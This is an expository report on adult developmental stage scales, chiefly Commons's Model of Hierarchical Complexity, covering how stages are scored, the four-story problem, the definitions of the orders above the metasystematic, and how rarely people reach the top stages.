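# Measuring reasoning above the top of human developmental scales

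## How developmental stages are defined and scored

Developmental stage scales rank reasoning by complexity. A psychologist collects a sample of someone's reasoning, such as an answer to a moral dilemma, and assigns it to one of a fixed series of stages, each built out of the one below. The approach goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how children come to understand number, space and cause. Piaget's last stage, formal operations, begins around adolescence. A person at this stage can state a hypothesis about abstract variables, work out what would follow if it were true, and check whether it does.

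Later researchers argued that some adults develop beyond formal operations, Piaget's last stage. As Commons describes their work in *Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity* (2007), these adults use formal operations as parts of a larger system and can therefore view formal reasoning from outside it. For example, while formal reasoning is enough to explain how a rise in price lowers demand, these adults might also compare two economic theories and ask whether they are consistent with each other. Psychologists call this more complex reasoning postformal, though they draw the line in different places. Commons's 2007 paper has three stages above Piaget's last one, while a second paper with nearly the same title, *Introduction to the model of hierarchical complexity and its relationship to postformal action*, has four.

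### The main scales

Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral judgment has three periods, preconventional, conventional and postconventional, with two stages in each. Roughly, people in the first period judge by punishment and advantage, people in the second by what others and society expect, and people in the third by principles that could justify a society's rules. Kohlberg worked out the stages by interviewing the same group of American schoolboys every four years. The developmental psychologist Theo Dawson points out in *Layers of Structure* (2001) that the theory has six stages but the scoring manual has criteria for only five.

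Jane Loevinger's scale covers ego development, the way a person makes sense of the self, other people and experience. Susanne Cook-Greuter began revising it in the mid-1980s because the existing theory and manuals could not adequately explain or score some of the responses she was collecting, especially late-stage ones. *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions* (Madl and Cook-Greuter, 2026) matches her stage names to Loevinger's. Self-Determining corresponds to Loevinger's Conscientious stage, Self-Questioning to Individualistic, Self-Actualizing to Autonomous, and Construct-Aware to Integrated. Cook-Greuter's last stage, Unitive, has no counterpart in Loevinger's scale.

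Robert Kegan's scale concerns how much of their own thinking people can examine. Kegan calls the assumptions a person looks through "subject" and those the person can look at "object". As people develop, assumptions move from subject to object. Berger, in *Using the Subject-Object Interview to Promote and Assess Self-Authorship*, names four adult forms of mind. Adults with a self-sovereign mind see mainly their own needs. Those with a socialized mind adopt the views of people they trust, and those with a self-authored mind judge by their own standards. Those with a self-transforming mind can also see that their own system of standards is incomplete, as all such systems are.

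Kurt Fischer's skill scale covers skills of any kind, from birth to level 13. As people move up the scale, they form representations of particular things, then abstractions, then principles. The same forms of argument recur within each tier. A speaker first defines a single concept, then links one concept to another in a line, then coordinates several aspects of several concepts at once. The Lectical scale is Dawson's refinement of the verbal part of Fischer's scale. Lectica, the organisation that maintains it, divides each level into a hundred points, so a score of 1137 falls in the second quarter of level 11.

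The Model of Hierarchical Complexity (MHC), which Michael Commons developed with colleagues, ranks tasks by how many times actions must organise simpler actions, under formal conditions that exclude mere chains of steps. This rank, called the task's order of hierarchical complexity, does not depend on who attempts the task. A performer's stage is the highest order of task they have completed successfully. The formal order requires relating one variable to another. The systematic order requires coordinating several such relations into one system, and the metasystematic order requires comparing, transforming or combining whole systems. Above these, Commons places the paradigmatic order, which requires fitting metasystems together into a new paradigm, and the cross-paradigmatic order, which requires coordinating paradigms into a new field.

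The numbering of these orders differs between papers. The metasystematic order is number 12 in Commons's 2007 paper but number 13 in *Using SAFMEDS and direct instruction to teach the model of hierarchical complexity* (Commons, Crone-Todd and Chen, 2014), because the newer list has an extra order near the bottom for the fixed responses of single-celled organisms. The newer list also adds a seventeenth order at the top, the meta-cross-paradigmatic. Some old numbers remain in the new table, which lists the formal order as number 11 but calls it "order 10" in the description of the next order. "Order 12" can therefore mean either systematic or metasystematic reasoning, so this report uses names from here on.

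| MHC order | Older number | Newer number | Lectical level | Kohlberg stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 10 | 11 | 10, abstract mappings | 3 |
| Systematic | 11 | 12 | 11, abstract systems | 4 |
| Metasystematic | 12 | 13 | 12, single principles | 5 |
| Paradigmatic | 13 | 14 | 13, principles mappings (by position only) | none |
| Cross-paradigmatic | 14 | 15 | none | none |

Evidence supports the first three rows. Dawson reports that she and a colleague applied the MHC's scoring rules to 219 of the model answers in Kohlberg's manual, and that his stages 3, 4 and 5 fell mainly at the formal, systematic and metasystematic orders. She also treats Fischer's levels as matching the MHC by definition up to the metasystematic order, and describes the two orders above it as hypothetical. Lectical level 13 is paired with the paradigmatic order only by counting up both lists. Ego stages and Kegan's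 forms of mind have no column because they are defined largely by the perspective people take on themselves, and matching them row by row would be guesswork.

### Collecting a performance

Psychologists collect the reasoning they score mainly through interviews, sentence completion and constructed tasks. A human or computer rater then assigns a stage by following a manual or rubric.

Kohlberg's interviewers read out a dilemma and asked what the person in it should do. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz steals a drug he cannot afford for his dying wife. Crain (1985) explains in *Theories of Development* that Kohlberg cared little whether people answered yes or no, and the interviewer kept asking why. Kegan's Subject-Object Interview has no set dilemma. Interviewees spend 60 to 90 minutes talking about recent experiences they choose themselves, and the interviewer asks what was most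 important, what was hardest and what was most at risk. Berger explains that the interviewer has to push to the edge of a person's understanding because someone with a self-authored mind still has socialized habits of thought. Without that pushing, the interviewer cannot tell whether a socialized answer is the most complex one the person can give. A trained scorer then reads the transcript.

Sentence completion is easier to administer. Loevinger's test gives people 36 unfinished sentences, with openings such as "When people are helpless…". The rater assigns a level to each completion and then combines the levels into a rating of the whole protocol. *A growing concern for meaning* used an 18-item short form. One rater with four weeks of training scored it, a more experienced rater checked the scores, and the researchers summed them. The sums correlated at 0.89 with the raters' overall impression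 of each protocol, so the two methods ranked people in much the same order in that study. Training raters takes far longer than giving the test. According to Madl and Cook-Greuter, certification in Cook-Greuter's system requires exact agreement with the expert standard on about 85 per cent of cases.

When researchers construct a task, they set its complexity before anyone responds. For example, *Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span* tested people aged 11 to 85 with a pencil-and-paper battery of inductive reasoning problems meant to span development from early childhood to adulthood. Commons and his colleagues have used balance-beam problems, in which people predict how a loaded beam will tip. Scoring requires little interpretation. Commons scores each task as either completed or not, and the most complex task a person completes determines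 their stage.

Interviews and sentence completions let people show whatever reasoning they have, but a scorer must then judge how complex it is. The designer of a constructed task makes that judgment beforehand, and so has to know what a more complex solution would require.

### One dilemma at three levels

Another of Kohlberg's dilemmas shows what raters look for. In the version printed in *Kohlberg Moral Dilemmas*, a classroom handout, fourteen-year-old Joe wants to go to camp. His father promises he can go if he saves the money himself, and Joe earns it on a paper round. Just before camp begins, the father decides to go on a fishing trip with friends but is short of money. The interviewer asks whether Joe should refuse to give his father the savings.

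Lectica illustrates its levels with the kinds of statements people make about Joe. At level 10, a respondent argues that Joe has a right to go because he met the condition his father set. This answer connects two abstractions, a right and a commitment, in a single line of reasoning, in which Joe has the right if and only if he met the condition.

A level 11 respondent brings in more variables and combines them. In the respondent's view, keeping the commitment and actually going to camp work together to promote Joe's growth, which is psychological, emotional and spiritual as well as physical. The concepts are also denser. For example, "personal integrity", which Lectica rarely finds below this level, combines fairness, honesty and trustworthiness into one idea that a speaker can use as a unit.

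Lectica's example of a level 12 answer is hardly about Joe: "Contracts are articulations of a unique human quality, mutual trust, which coordinates human relations." The earlier answers reason about one promise within one family, whereas this speaker treats contracts in general as one expression of a principle that organises relations between people, each of whom is already a complex system. In 2014 Commons and colleagues used almost the same sentence, with promises added to contracts, to illustrate the metasystematic order. Their example for the systematic order is closer to ordinary advice: promises help to build trust, so making them is generally better than not making them, even though people cannot always keep them.

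Length and vocabulary are poor guides to these differences. The level 12 sentence is shorter than the level 11 one, and anybody could memorise it. Lectica warns that none of its examples would be evidence of a level, because a scorer needs to see the larger argument around a concept. One respondent who said the sentence about mutual trust might go on to show how the principle settles a conflict between family obligations and contract law, while another might have nothing to add when the interviewer asked why.

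In an interview that Dawson prints, one adult argued that Joe had made a "contract with himself" to save the money for his own growth, and that a father's responsibility for support and moral guidance gives him no jurisdiction over his son's earnings. Lectica lists "verbal contract" among the concepts that are uncommon below level 11, but the respondent may mean little more by "contract" than a firm intention. A rater has to work out whether the respondent treats expectations, rights and parental duties as dependent on one another or lists them as separate reasons for the same verdict.

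### Matching examples and reading structure

Raters make that decision in two broad ways. One is to match the response to examples. Raters using Kohlberg's manual look for the model answer that best matches what the respondent said on the same issue, and raters of Loevinger's test work similarly from manuals of sample completions. The other is to score how a response organises information, whatever the information is about, as in the manual by Commons, Miller and colleagues (2005), *Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System (HCSS)*. STAGES, a later method for sentence completions, also replaces examples with questions about form. According to *Leveraging on large language model to classify sentences*, the rater asks whether the objects in a sentence are concrete, subtle or "metaware", whether they are individual or collective, and whether the writer's orientation is receptive, active, reciprocal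 or interpenetrative. The answers place the sentence at one of twelve levels.

In practice the two ways overlap. Dawson had eight expert raters think aloud while they scored up to 42 passages. In one passage, a respondent thought a good life was possible without education but would be "richer" with it, because "your mind would be open to a lot more things". A rater using the MHC's rules first took "richer" to mean money, which would have made the idea concrete. She then saw that it referred to open-mindedness and was at least abstract. Next she noticed that the respondent had linked two abstract variables, education opening the mind and an open mind enriching life, which made the passage at least formal. Both phrases could have had a more complex meaning, so she looked for signs of one, found only an individual's point of view, and scored the passage as formal. The other seven raters gave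 it the same score, some for quite different reasons.

Six of the eight raters used the rules of the Model of Hierarchical Complexity (MHC), and the other two used Kohlberg's system and a related one for ideas about the good life. On average, scores from the two groups fell within one full order of each other 97.6 per cent of the time, and within half an order 71.4 per cent of the time. Dawson concludes that the systems tap a common core of structure. The first figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the available range was only six orders, from primary to metasystematic, and a tolerance of one order counts a systematic and a metasystematic score for the same passage as agreement. The two raters who did not use the MHC had also helped to develop the systems they used, and they worked from the underlying principles without opening the manual. A newly trained rater matching answers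 to printed examples might have diverged more.

Lectica now scores entirely by computer, using a method that began with vocabulary. Dempsey's *The Lectical Scale* describes the pilot study, in which Dawson and a colleague split 1,014 interviews already scored by human raters into two halves. From the first half they listed the words used at each level and removed every word that also appeared at a lower level, leaving the words that first appeared at each level, up to single principles. The distribution of these words predicted the human scores with a correlation of .98. The dictionary has since grown to more than 40,000 items. The program scores whole texts, never lone phrases, which fits Lectica's warning, but it learned to recognize each level from texts that people had scored.

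### Comparison with people and comparison with tasks

An IQ score compares a person's result with those of other people the same age, so a score of 130 means a better result than about 98 per cent of them. An MHC stage instead depends on the task the person completes. Someone who completes a metasystematic task performs at the metasystematic stage, whether or not anyone else could do the same. Since the MHC derives a task's order from analysis of the task, it can in principle assign an order to a task that no human has completed.

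Most of the other scales fall somewhere between. Their stages are defined by structure, but their scoring manuals were written from the answers of a particular group of people, the norming sample, and the limits of that sample can distort the scale. Kohlberg's lower stages are a documented case. His youngest boys were ten, an age at which abstract concepts are typically already emerging. Dawson reports a comparison of 637 interviews scored under both Kohlberg's system and the MHC's. From the formal to the metasystematic order, the two systems agreed within half an order 84 to 89 per cent of the time. At the concrete and abstract orders, they did so only 50 to 61 per cent of the time. She attributes this to Kohlberg's sample being too advanced to show him what simpler moral reasoning looks like. The top of a scale could have the same weakness if its manual was based on too few complex performances.

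To test whether tasks really form the sequence a theory predicts, researchers often use the Rasch model, which places people and tasks on a single line. It gives the probability P that a person passes a task as

P = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the task's difficulty, both in units called logits. Only the difference between them matters. Take a person with an ability of 2. On a task of difficulty 2, the chance of passing is 50 per cent. On an easier task of difficulty 1, the difference is 1 and the chance rises to about 73 per cent. On a task of difficulty 4, it drops to about 12 per cent.

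Researchers estimate both quantities from a table of which people passed which tasks. If stages are real steps, tasks of the same order should cluster on the line, with gaps between clusters. If complexity grows smoothly, or if the theory has the order wrong, the clusters will overlap. Dempsey presents Dawson's analyses as showing clear separation between levels, and Commons cites a study in which the order of a task correlated at .92 with Rasch-scaled performance. These results support the sequence for the range of tasks that people have answered. Researchers can still use the MHC to assign an order to a task that nobody has attempted, but they have no responses from which to estimate b.

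## The metasystematic, paradigmatic and cross-paradigmatic orders

The MHC defines its orders by a rule for building complex actions out of simpler ones. Each use moves up one order, and the rule sets no highest order. Whether psychologists can use it to rank reasoning more complex than any person has produced depends on what the rule requires and how well it identifies real tasks near the top of the scale.

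### Three conditions for a higher order

An action belongs to a higher order if it meets three conditions: it is defined in terms of actions of the next lower order, it organises those actions, and it organises them in a non-arbitrary way. Commons and Richards (2002), in *Organizing Components into Combinations*, explain what "arbitrary" means by listing looser ways of combining actions. Someone who adds 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 repeats a single action. A worksheet with both addition and multiplication problems is a mixture. Washing the dishes and then taking out the trash is a chain, since either chore could come first. None of these combinations is of a higher order than its component actions.

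Commons uses 3 × (4 + 1) as a simple example of a higher-order task. Adding and multiplying each belong to the primary order. A child has to coordinate them by adding 4 and 1 to get 5, then multiplying by 3 to get 15. A child who ignores the brackets and multiplies first gets 13. The coordination is not arbitrary, because changing the sequence changes the answer, so the expression belongs to the concrete order, one above its parts.

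Commons distinguishes this kind of complexity from the amount of information in a task, which he calls horizontal complexity and measures in yes-no questions. Finding out how twenty pennies landed takes twenty questions, compared with one for a single penny. This is more work, but it only requires repeating the same action.

With orders assigned to tasks, Commons defines a performer's stage by a formula:

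stage(S, A) = max{h(a) | a ∈ A and S completed a successfully}

Here S is the performer, A is a collection of actions, and h(a) is the order of hierarchical complexity of an action a in that collection. Suppose A contains 4 + 1, 3 × 5 and 3 × (4 + 1). A child who answers 5, 15 and 13 has completed only the two primary tasks, so the child's stage on this collection is primary. A child who answers 5, 15 and 15 performs at the concrete stage. One success at an order is enough, even if the child fails every other task of that order. Nobody can score above the order of the most complex task in the collection.

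The formula does not specify what counts as completing a task. A child could reach 15 by adding 5 + 5 + 5, and Commons acknowledges that simple addition gives the same answer. In their scoring manual, Commons and colleagues credit the higher stage to someone who reaches the answer by coordinating the simpler actions. A scorer who follows the manual therefore needs to know both the child's answer and how the child reached it.

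### From variables to metasystems

At each postformal order, people work on what the order below produces. At the formal order, just below the postformal orders, a person works with variables and produces a relation between them. For example, a physics student might vary how hard she pushes a cart and find that its acceleration rises in proportion to the push.

Systematic reasoning combines relations like that one into a system. The student now finds that the push, the mass of the cart, the slope and the friction all affect the acceleration, and she has to work out how they act together. In *Four Postformal Stages*, Commons and Richards place most standard science at this order. They also think a characteristic weakness of this order is that people tend to regard their own system as the single true one and to reject other systems, and even the data of people who hold them.

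A person reasoning at the metasystematic order builds a metasystem, a framework for comparing or combining whole systems. Commons, Richards and Kuhn (1982), in *Systematic and Metasystematic Reasoning*, take an example from general relativity. Physicists had one system for inertial mass, a body's resistance to acceleration, and another for gravitational mass, which determines its weight in a given gravitational field. Einstein's equivalence principle states that the two systems have the same structure, so any relation that holds in one also holds in the other. A physicist in a small sealed room who feels the floor pressing upwards cannot tell by experiment whether the room is standing in a gravitational field or accelerating through empty space.

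The equivalence principle describes how two systems are related, and neither system contains it. Commons and colleagues take this as a sign that metasystematic reasoning does not reduce to systematic reasoning. They also claim, more strongly, that no proposition within a system can describe a property of that system, but this is not true in general. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that statements of ordinary arithmetic can encode claims about arithmetic itself, including the claim that it is consistent, although arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Comparing systems may still be more complex than working inside one, but logic alone does not guarantee this for every task, so researchers have to show it for the task they set.

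### The four-story problem

Commons, Richards and Kuhn built a task for this purpose. Participants read four short stories, each ranking combinations of three things. A president compares the economic value of three US states, a gambler has favourite colours of casino chip, a diner in Madras chooses between dishes, and a jeweller weighs broken gold jewellery on a balance. Participants then decide, judging only by the rankings, which stories are most alike and which differ most from those, and explain why.

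| Story | Single items | Pairs | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| States: Indiana, Washington, Oregon | I > W = O | W+I > O+I > O+W | I against O+W |
| Chips: gold, silver, bronze | G > S > B | G+S > G+B > S+B | G against S+B |
| Dishes: curry, birani, alu paratha | C > B > A | C+B > C+A > B+A > C+B | C against B+A |
| Jewellery: necklaces, pins, earrings | N > P > E | N+P > N+E > P+E | N against P+E |

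The first three stories state most of these rankings outright. In the jewellery story, participants have to deduce how the pairs rank from two rules the jeweller has noticed. The first is that adding the same object to both pans leaves the heavier pan heavier. The second is that if one combination outweighs another, and that one outweighs a third, then the first outweighs the third. By the first rule, for example, a necklace and a pin must outweigh a necklace and an earring, since a pin outweighs an earring.

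The chips and the jewellery have the same structure. Replacing gold with necklaces, silver with pins and bronze with earrings turns every line of the chip ranking into a line of the jewellery ranking, and even the undecided comparison matches. The states differ slightly, because Washington and Oregon are worth the same alone, but Washington is worth more when each is combined with Indiana. Only the dishes have no ranking, because the diner's preferences among pairs run in a circle.

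To score as metasystematic, a participant had to compare the stories as structures, which many never did. One grouped the first three stories because they were about people's opinions, whereas the jeweller dealt with facts. Commons and colleagues scored this as concrete reasoning. Participants at the systematic level worked out whole stories but compared them two at a time, without a common framework.

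Within that range, the researchers distinguished three levels that participants reached. At the lowest, the comparison was incomplete. At the next, participants worked out all four structures and compared them by one property, such as whether the value of a pair followed from the values of its parts. One participant at this level read the restaurant story at least five times looking for a mistake before concluding that the diner was the one who was confused. At the highest level, participants realised that "similar" could mean several things and tried more than one basis for comparison.

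The sample consisted of 110 volunteers from private universities in the north-eastern United States, who took about an hour on average. Of the 71 graduate students, 27 reached one of the metasystematic levels, 21 were systematic, and 23 were formal or concrete. Of the 39 undergraduates, two were metasystematic and five systematic. Commons and colleagues also described a fourth metasystematic level, at which a person would construct a general theory of ordered systems and consider whether their axioms were complete, consistent and decidable. Nobody reached this level, and its description came from theory alone, which the MHC allows in principle.

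If metasystematic reasoning builds on formal reasoning, people who cannot reason formally should not be able to reason metasystematically. The researchers gave 73 of the participants a standard test of formal operations, Piaget's pendulum problem, in which a person works out what determines how fast a pendulum swings. Thirty-one of the 73 scored as systematic or metasystematic on the stories, and 30 of those 31 had shown full formal reasoning about the pendulum. This result fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because 64 of the 73 passed the pendulum problem. About 27 of the 31 would therefore have been expected to pass even if the two tests were unrelated. A stronger test would need more people who fail the pendulum problem.

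The scoring was also less clear-cut than the solution. Commons and colleagues developed their levels from 25 of the responses and then applied them to the other 85. One pair of raters scored 55 of these and agreed on the level 76 per cent of the time, while another pair scored 61 and agreed 62 per cent of the time. The raters settled their differences by discussion. One participant wrongly decided that the jewellery story differed most from the others, but she received the lowest metasystematic score because she had compared the stories as structures. Although Commons scores tasks only as completed or not, the raters gave credit for a kind of reasoning that had not produced the correct answer.

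When 41 of the graduate students did the problem again, immediately or eight months later, 20 stayed at the same level, 16 moved up and five moved down. The researchers attributed the gains mainly to practice. They cautioned that this kind of reasoning may be confined to formal, abstract problems and play little part in everyday thought. Commons and Richards report a later comparison in which scores on a multisystem task were related to scores on Kohlberg's moral interview and on an interview about the good life, but not to scores on Loevinger's sentence completion test. The skill therefore seems to extend somewhat beyond ranking puzzles.

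### Paradigms and fields

For the paradigmatic order, Commons and Richards use examples from the history of science instead of constructed problems. A person reasoning at this order works on metasystems and produces a new paradigm. Commons and Richards suggest that a new paradigm is often needed when existing metasystems are incomplete and any addition to them would create an inconsistency. Their main example is the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who united electricity and magnetism.

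Before Maxwell, Ørsted had shown that an electric current deflects a compass needle, Ampère had worked out the forces between currents, and Faraday had found that a changing magnetic field produces a current. Maxwell combined these results in one set of equations for electric and magnetic fields. In the modern account, Ampère's law conflicted with the conservation of charge wherever charge builds up, and a term Maxwell added removes the conflict. The equations imply that waves can travel through the fields at a speed of 1/√(μ₀ε₀), where μ₀ is a magnetic constant and ε₀ an electric one. This speed matches the speed of light, a result that neither the study of electricity nor the study of magnetism could have produced by itself.

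Maxwell clearly coordinated a great deal of earlier theory, but it is harder to show that his achievement was paradigmatic rather than metasystematic. An analyst would have to identify the systems already compared within the theory of electricity, do the same for magnetism, and then show that Maxwell coordinated the two comparisons. Commons and Richards name the physicists Maxwell built on and call their work metasystems, but they do not carry out this analysis. In outline, Maxwell's unification looks much like the equivalence principle, which also brought two bodies of theory into one framework and which Commons had earlier classed as metasystematic.

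Commons and Richards do describe what came of Maxwell's work, including the path it opened to Einstein and to modern particle physics. Their definition of the paradigmatic order has the same emphasis, saying that people reasoning at this order "create new fields out of multiple metasystems". The lower orders are defined by logical form. A systematic argument coordinates several relations, and a metasystematic one might establish that two systems have the same structure. A scorer can look for these features in a text. But a field also needs colleagues, students and later results. If Maxwell had never shown anyone his equations, he would not have founded a field, even though his reasoning would have been just as complex.

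The emphasis on new fields also blurs the line between this order and the next. At the cross-paradigmatic order, people work on paradigms and produce a new field or profoundly transform an old one. Commons and Richards credit Copernicus, Newton, Darwin and Einstein with this kind of reasoning. They say that not all interdisciplinary research qualifies, and give psychobiology as an exception. In their view, such work might create a new paradigm, as psychophysics did, but not a new field. Yet later tables of the MHC's orders give evolutionary developmental biology, which joins two branches of biology, as an example of a cross-paradigmatic product. It is not obvious why evolutionary developmental biology should count as a new field if psychobiology does not, and the definitions include no test for deciding.

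Commons and Richards accept that the cross-paradigmatic order is poorly understood. They write that researchers can only identify and analyse historical examples, because so few people can solve tasks of this complexity, and that it may take time to recognise a piece of work as cross-paradigmatic. New work would therefore be difficult to score, since part of the evidence would not exist yet.

The definition of the paradigmatic order is thin partly because of how the order entered the scale. By 1978 Commons and Richards had most of their sequence, but not the systematic or paradigmatic stages. Herb Koplowitz, another theorist of adult development, pointed out that if there are metasystems, there must be simpler systems for them to be about. At a lecture at Harvard, Elena Jomar similarly argued that if there was a cross-paradigmatic stage, there had to be a paradigmatic stage below it. Both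 inferred a missing stage from the one above it. Researchers then tested for systematic reasoning with problems like the four stories, but the case for the paradigmatic stage still rested mainly on examples from history.

### Whether the scale has an upper limit

In 2014 Ross, Commons and three colleagues proposed adding a meta-cross-paradigmatic order to the top of the scale, at which a person reflects on cross-paradigmatic operations and explains how they work and where they fail. The argument for it has the same form as for the lower orders. If people can carry out cross-paradigmatic operations, someone can reason about those operations. But explaining an operation is different from organising several operations into something new. A historian could explain the limits of Darwin's synthesis without being able to produce a comparable one, and might need only systematic reasoning to do it.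 The tables that list evolutionary developmental biology as a cross-paradigmatic product have no example for the order above it. Ross and her colleagues themselves found the model's descriptions of the upper orders too imprecise, as the psychologist Gerald Young had in 2011.

The general argument for an open-ended scale comes from the definition of order in *Presenting the Formal Theory of Hierarchical Complexity* (2008). Every task has an order, which is a natural number, and there is no largest natural number. For any order n, an action that meets the three conditions with respect to actions of order n has order n + 1. This definition does not refer to humans, so the scale should not stop at the highest order humans can reach.

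This argument shows that every task has an order number, but some numbers may still have no tasks. To show that an order above the cross-paradigmatic exists in more than name, researchers would have to describe an action that meets the conditions for that order, even if nobody could perform it.

Applying the conditions repeatedly does not automatically produce such an action. Placing 3 × (4 + 1) inside a larger expression gives, for example, 2 × (3 × (4 + 1) + 1). The outer calculation uses the inner one, organises it, and depends on the right sequence. If that were enough to raise the order, each further pair of brackets would raise it again. One pair makes the task concrete, so two would make it abstract, three formal, four systematic and five metasystematic. A ten-year-old who worked outwards from the innermost brackets would then outperform most of the graduate students who tried the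 four-story problem. Commons and Richards can avoid this result by treating the extra brackets as repetition, and the conditions as Commons states them also require the organisation to be new. But the classification then depends mostly on that requirement, and whoever applies the rule has to decide whether an organisation is new.

Deciding whether a coordination is arbitrary raises a similar difficulty. In arithmetic, anyone can check by changing the sequence and seeing whether the answer changes. Commons and Richards word the general case less exactly, saying that an unspecified change in the coordination must not "severely" alter the meaning of the task. Deciding what is too severe for an argument about promises or a theory of evolution takes judgement, and the four-story raters often judged differently even though their problem had a definite solution. For a new scientific theory, the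 check may come from outside the reasoning. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected electromagnetic waves in the late 1880s, after Maxwell had died. His experiments gave physicists strong grounds, which the equations alone could not provide, for believing that Maxwell had joined electricity and magnetism correctly.

Another assumption is that each task breaks down into simpler actions in only one way. Commons describes the distributive act in 3 × (4 + 1) as the "singular proper sequence" of adding and multiplying. Under the distributive law, however, a child can also multiply each number in the brackets by 3 and then add the results (3 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 15). A child can also add 5 + 5 + 5, without multiplying at all. A computer breaks the calculation into operations on zeros and ones, which Commons places at the bottom of his scale. If the order depends on which of these routes a performer takes,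 it is not a property of the task alone.

One possible repair is to define a task's order by the simplest way to complete it. The order would then be well defined but hard to establish, because proving that a task requires metasystematic reasoning would mean ruling out every systematic way of doing it, including ways nobody has thought of. Computer scientists face a similar problem when they try to prove that a calculation cannot be done in fewer steps, and such proofs are notoriously difficult.

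The size of the task also matters. Commons, Richards and Kuhn classed the equivalence principle as metasystematic, while Commons and Richards later classed Einstein's creation of relativity as cross-paradigmatic, arguing that it coordinated non-Euclidean geometry with classical physics. Both classifications could be right, since the principle is only one part of the theory. If so, a single achievement has several orders, depending on how much of it the analyst counts as the task. Commons and Richards recognise a related limit, citing a theorem of the model that allows a linear order of development only within a single domain and a single sequence of tasks.

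The definition avoids human norms in one important sense, since the chips and the jewellery would have the same structure however many people could see it. Commons, Li and colleagues call the model an a priori measure of difficulty, one made before anyone attempts the task. They postulate only an ordinal scale, so the orders rank tasks without fixing the distance between one order and the next.

Commons and his colleagues, writing on the website Integral World, go further and describe the order of a task as "content- and scale-free". Learning Discourses' *Model of Hierarchical Complexity*, a reference entry on the theory, questions the connection between its mathematical foundation and the claim that it is free of cultural and species bias. The doubt is reasonable near the top of the scale. Arithmetic has the same rules everywhere, but what counts as a paradigm or a field depends on how a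 scientific community divides up its work. The scoring manual compares the model to a perfect circle, which nobody can draw. That comparison suits the three conditions better than the labels at the top of the list, because a perfect circle can at least be defined exactly.

The scale's rule is therefore open-ended, but so far little else about the scale is. Researchers have a checkable task for the metasystematic order, but mostly names and historical examples for the orders above it.

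### Support and finding the question

The researchers helped every participant in the four-story problem by writing the stories, telling people to attend only to the rankings, and asking which stories were most alike. Developmental psychologists call this kind of help "support". Commons and Richards treat it as one factor in how difficult an action is, along with the task's order and horizontal complexity.

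They count up from a baseline of solving, without further help, a problem that someone else has posed. Finding the question oneself adds one order of complexity, finding a problem that addresses the question adds a second, and identifying the underlying phenomenon adds a third. By this count, a task that is formal when a teacher sets it becomes systematic for someone who has to find the question, metasystematic for someone who also has to devise the problem, and paradigmatic for someone who starts with only an unexplained phenomenon that no one else has noticed.

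This is why Commons and Richards hold that making an innovation is much harder than learning about it afterwards. A physics student can learn Maxwell's equations in a term. The textbook supplies the phenomena, the notation, the questions and exercises with known answers, none of which Maxwell had in that form. A good explanation of his theory is therefore not evidence that the student reasons at the paradigmatic order, because it may only require following a system that someone else has laid out.

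The general point is convincing, but the exact figures are not. Commons and Richards rely on work by Patricia Arlin, who proposed in the 1970s that adults move beyond formal operations when they begin to find problems as well as solve them. An increase makes sense structurally, since a person looking for a good problem has to think about how problems get solved, and so makes problem solving an object of thought. But Commons, Richards and Kuhn had criticised Arlin's proposal in 1982, because children probably find problems well before they reach formal operations. Adding one order to the order of the problem posed avoids that objection, since a child's question would then be only one order above a child's problem, but it does not explain why the increase should be exactly one order each time.

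Some discoveries also owe much to luck. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896 after cloudy weather led him to put his uranium salts away in a drawer with a photographic plate. He needed knowledge to see that the darkened plate was strange, but noticing it was probably not three orders more complex than solving a problem about it would have been. Taken literally, the figures would also place inventing the four-story problem at the meta-cross-paradigmatic order, three above metasystematic, unless the existing mathematics of rankings counts as support.

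Support also complicates the idea that a task has the same order whoever performs it. Commons can keep that idea by saying that finding a question and answering it is a different and larger task than only answering it. A scorer then has to know which task a person carried out. If two people handed in the same comparison of two economic theories, the scorer could not tell from the text that one had noticed the conflict between the theories unaided and the other had found it in a lecturer's essay question.

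## The highest stages observed in people

Theorists defined the upper stages largely by reasoning about what should come next, so psychologists still had to find people who reason that way, and they have found few. On each of the main scales, scored responses become scarce near the top, and on Kohlberg's scale none reach the last stage.

### Where the human data run out

Kohlberg's data end at stage 5. His sixth stage describes people who judge by universal principles of justice, which they would accept no matter which person in the dilemma they were. Crain explains that Kohlberg at first scored some people at this stage but later stopped, because he and other researchers were not finding people who reasoned this way consistently and because he had concluded that his dilemmas did not separate stage 6 answers from stage 5 ones. He kept stage 6 as a theoretical stage and scored all postconventional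 answers as stage 5. The manual Dawson describes in her paper for the Jean Piaget Society therefore has no criteria for stage 6.

If Kohlberg was right that almost nobody reasons at stage 6, better dilemmas would not help. If the problem is instead that his dilemmas fail to bring out such reasoning, some of the people he scored at stage 5 may have been capable of it. Commons and Bresette's *Illuminating Major Creative Innovators with the Model of Hierarchical Complexity* places stage 6 at the paradigmatic order. Nobody can check this match the way Dawson checked the matches for lower stages, because the manual has no model answers for stage 6.

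Loevinger had few people at her highest stage, Integrated, on whom to base its scoring criteria. Murray (2020), in *Investigating the Validity of the Ogive Aggregation Method*, quotes her warning that cases at the extremes are so rare that "theory or intuition is a more reliable guide" than her statistical rule. Cook-Greuter later described two stages at the top of the scale, Construct-Aware and Unitive. Murray treats both as divisions of Loevinger's last stage, but when Cook-Greuter later matched her stages to Loevinger's, she gave Unitive no counterpart. It is therefore unclear whether she extended the scale upwards or divided its top more finely. Her manual has more than 16,000 sample completions, but for these two stages raters rely more on general rules than on examples.

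Terri O'Fallon, who developed STAGES after years of scoring with Cook-Greuter's method, divides the same region into four levels, numbered 5.0, 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5. Murray analysed 740 STAGES tests that 644 people took between 2009 and 2018. Each test had 36 sentences to complete.

| STAGES level | Tests with this overall score | Single completions with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 281 | 6,839 |
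| 5.0 | 131 | 1,522 |
| 5.5 | 62 | 874 |
| 6.0 | 10 | 146 |
| 6.5 | 4 | 36 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the tests reached the top two levels. Of the 26,640 completions, 36 scored 6.5, the same number one person writes in a single test. O'Fallon has scored a few more high-level tests for small projects outside this database, but Murray considers the numbers at 6.5 too small for confident conclusions.

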